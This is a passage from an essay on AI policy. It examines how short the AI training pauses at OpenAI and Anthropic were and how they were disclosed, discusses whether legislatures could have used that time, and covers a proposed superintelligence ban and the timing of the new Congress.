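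The public also had little chance to use the time. OpenAI first reported its two-week pause on 18 August, after it had ended. People knew about the September pause within days, but OpenAI did not disclose until 23 October that training had resumed 22 days earlier. Anthropic, by contrast, announced an approximate end date for its pretraining delay about a month in advance. That would be enough time for a committee hearing or a citizens' assembly, but only if somebody had already prepared one.

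The pauses were also too short for new laws. OpenAI's lasted 25 days, about 7% of the year that California needed for SB 53. A legislature might achieve a great deal in two years even if it achieved nothing in 25 days, so the lack of new laws is almost no evidence against a longer slowdown.

The cases are better evidence of who decides how to use the time. Companies controlled the pauses and used them to work on the problems that had forced them to stop or worried them most. They had engineers ready to do this and could judge within days whether a fix worked. No government agency had a comparable plan for public deliberation, so no one was responsible for using the pauses for it. For a longer slowdown, a government could assign this work in advance, for example by scheduling a legislative vote or funding an assembly to report before the limits expired.

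Some politicians want to decide permanently against building superintelligence instead of debating it during a slowdown. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban it, and Casar repeated the call for a ban in response to Amodei's November essay, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The bill would prevent companies from building superintelligence before the public is ready, but a later generation that wanted it would first have to repeal the law.

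*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that most AI legislation in the United States had stalled under a Republican Congress. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and their leaders have supported calls for an AI law, though Trump may oppose it. Anthropic plans to start its postponed training run that same month, so its six-week delay will fall almost entirely before the new Congress can act. A delay starting in January would overlap with a Congress more likely to use the time.
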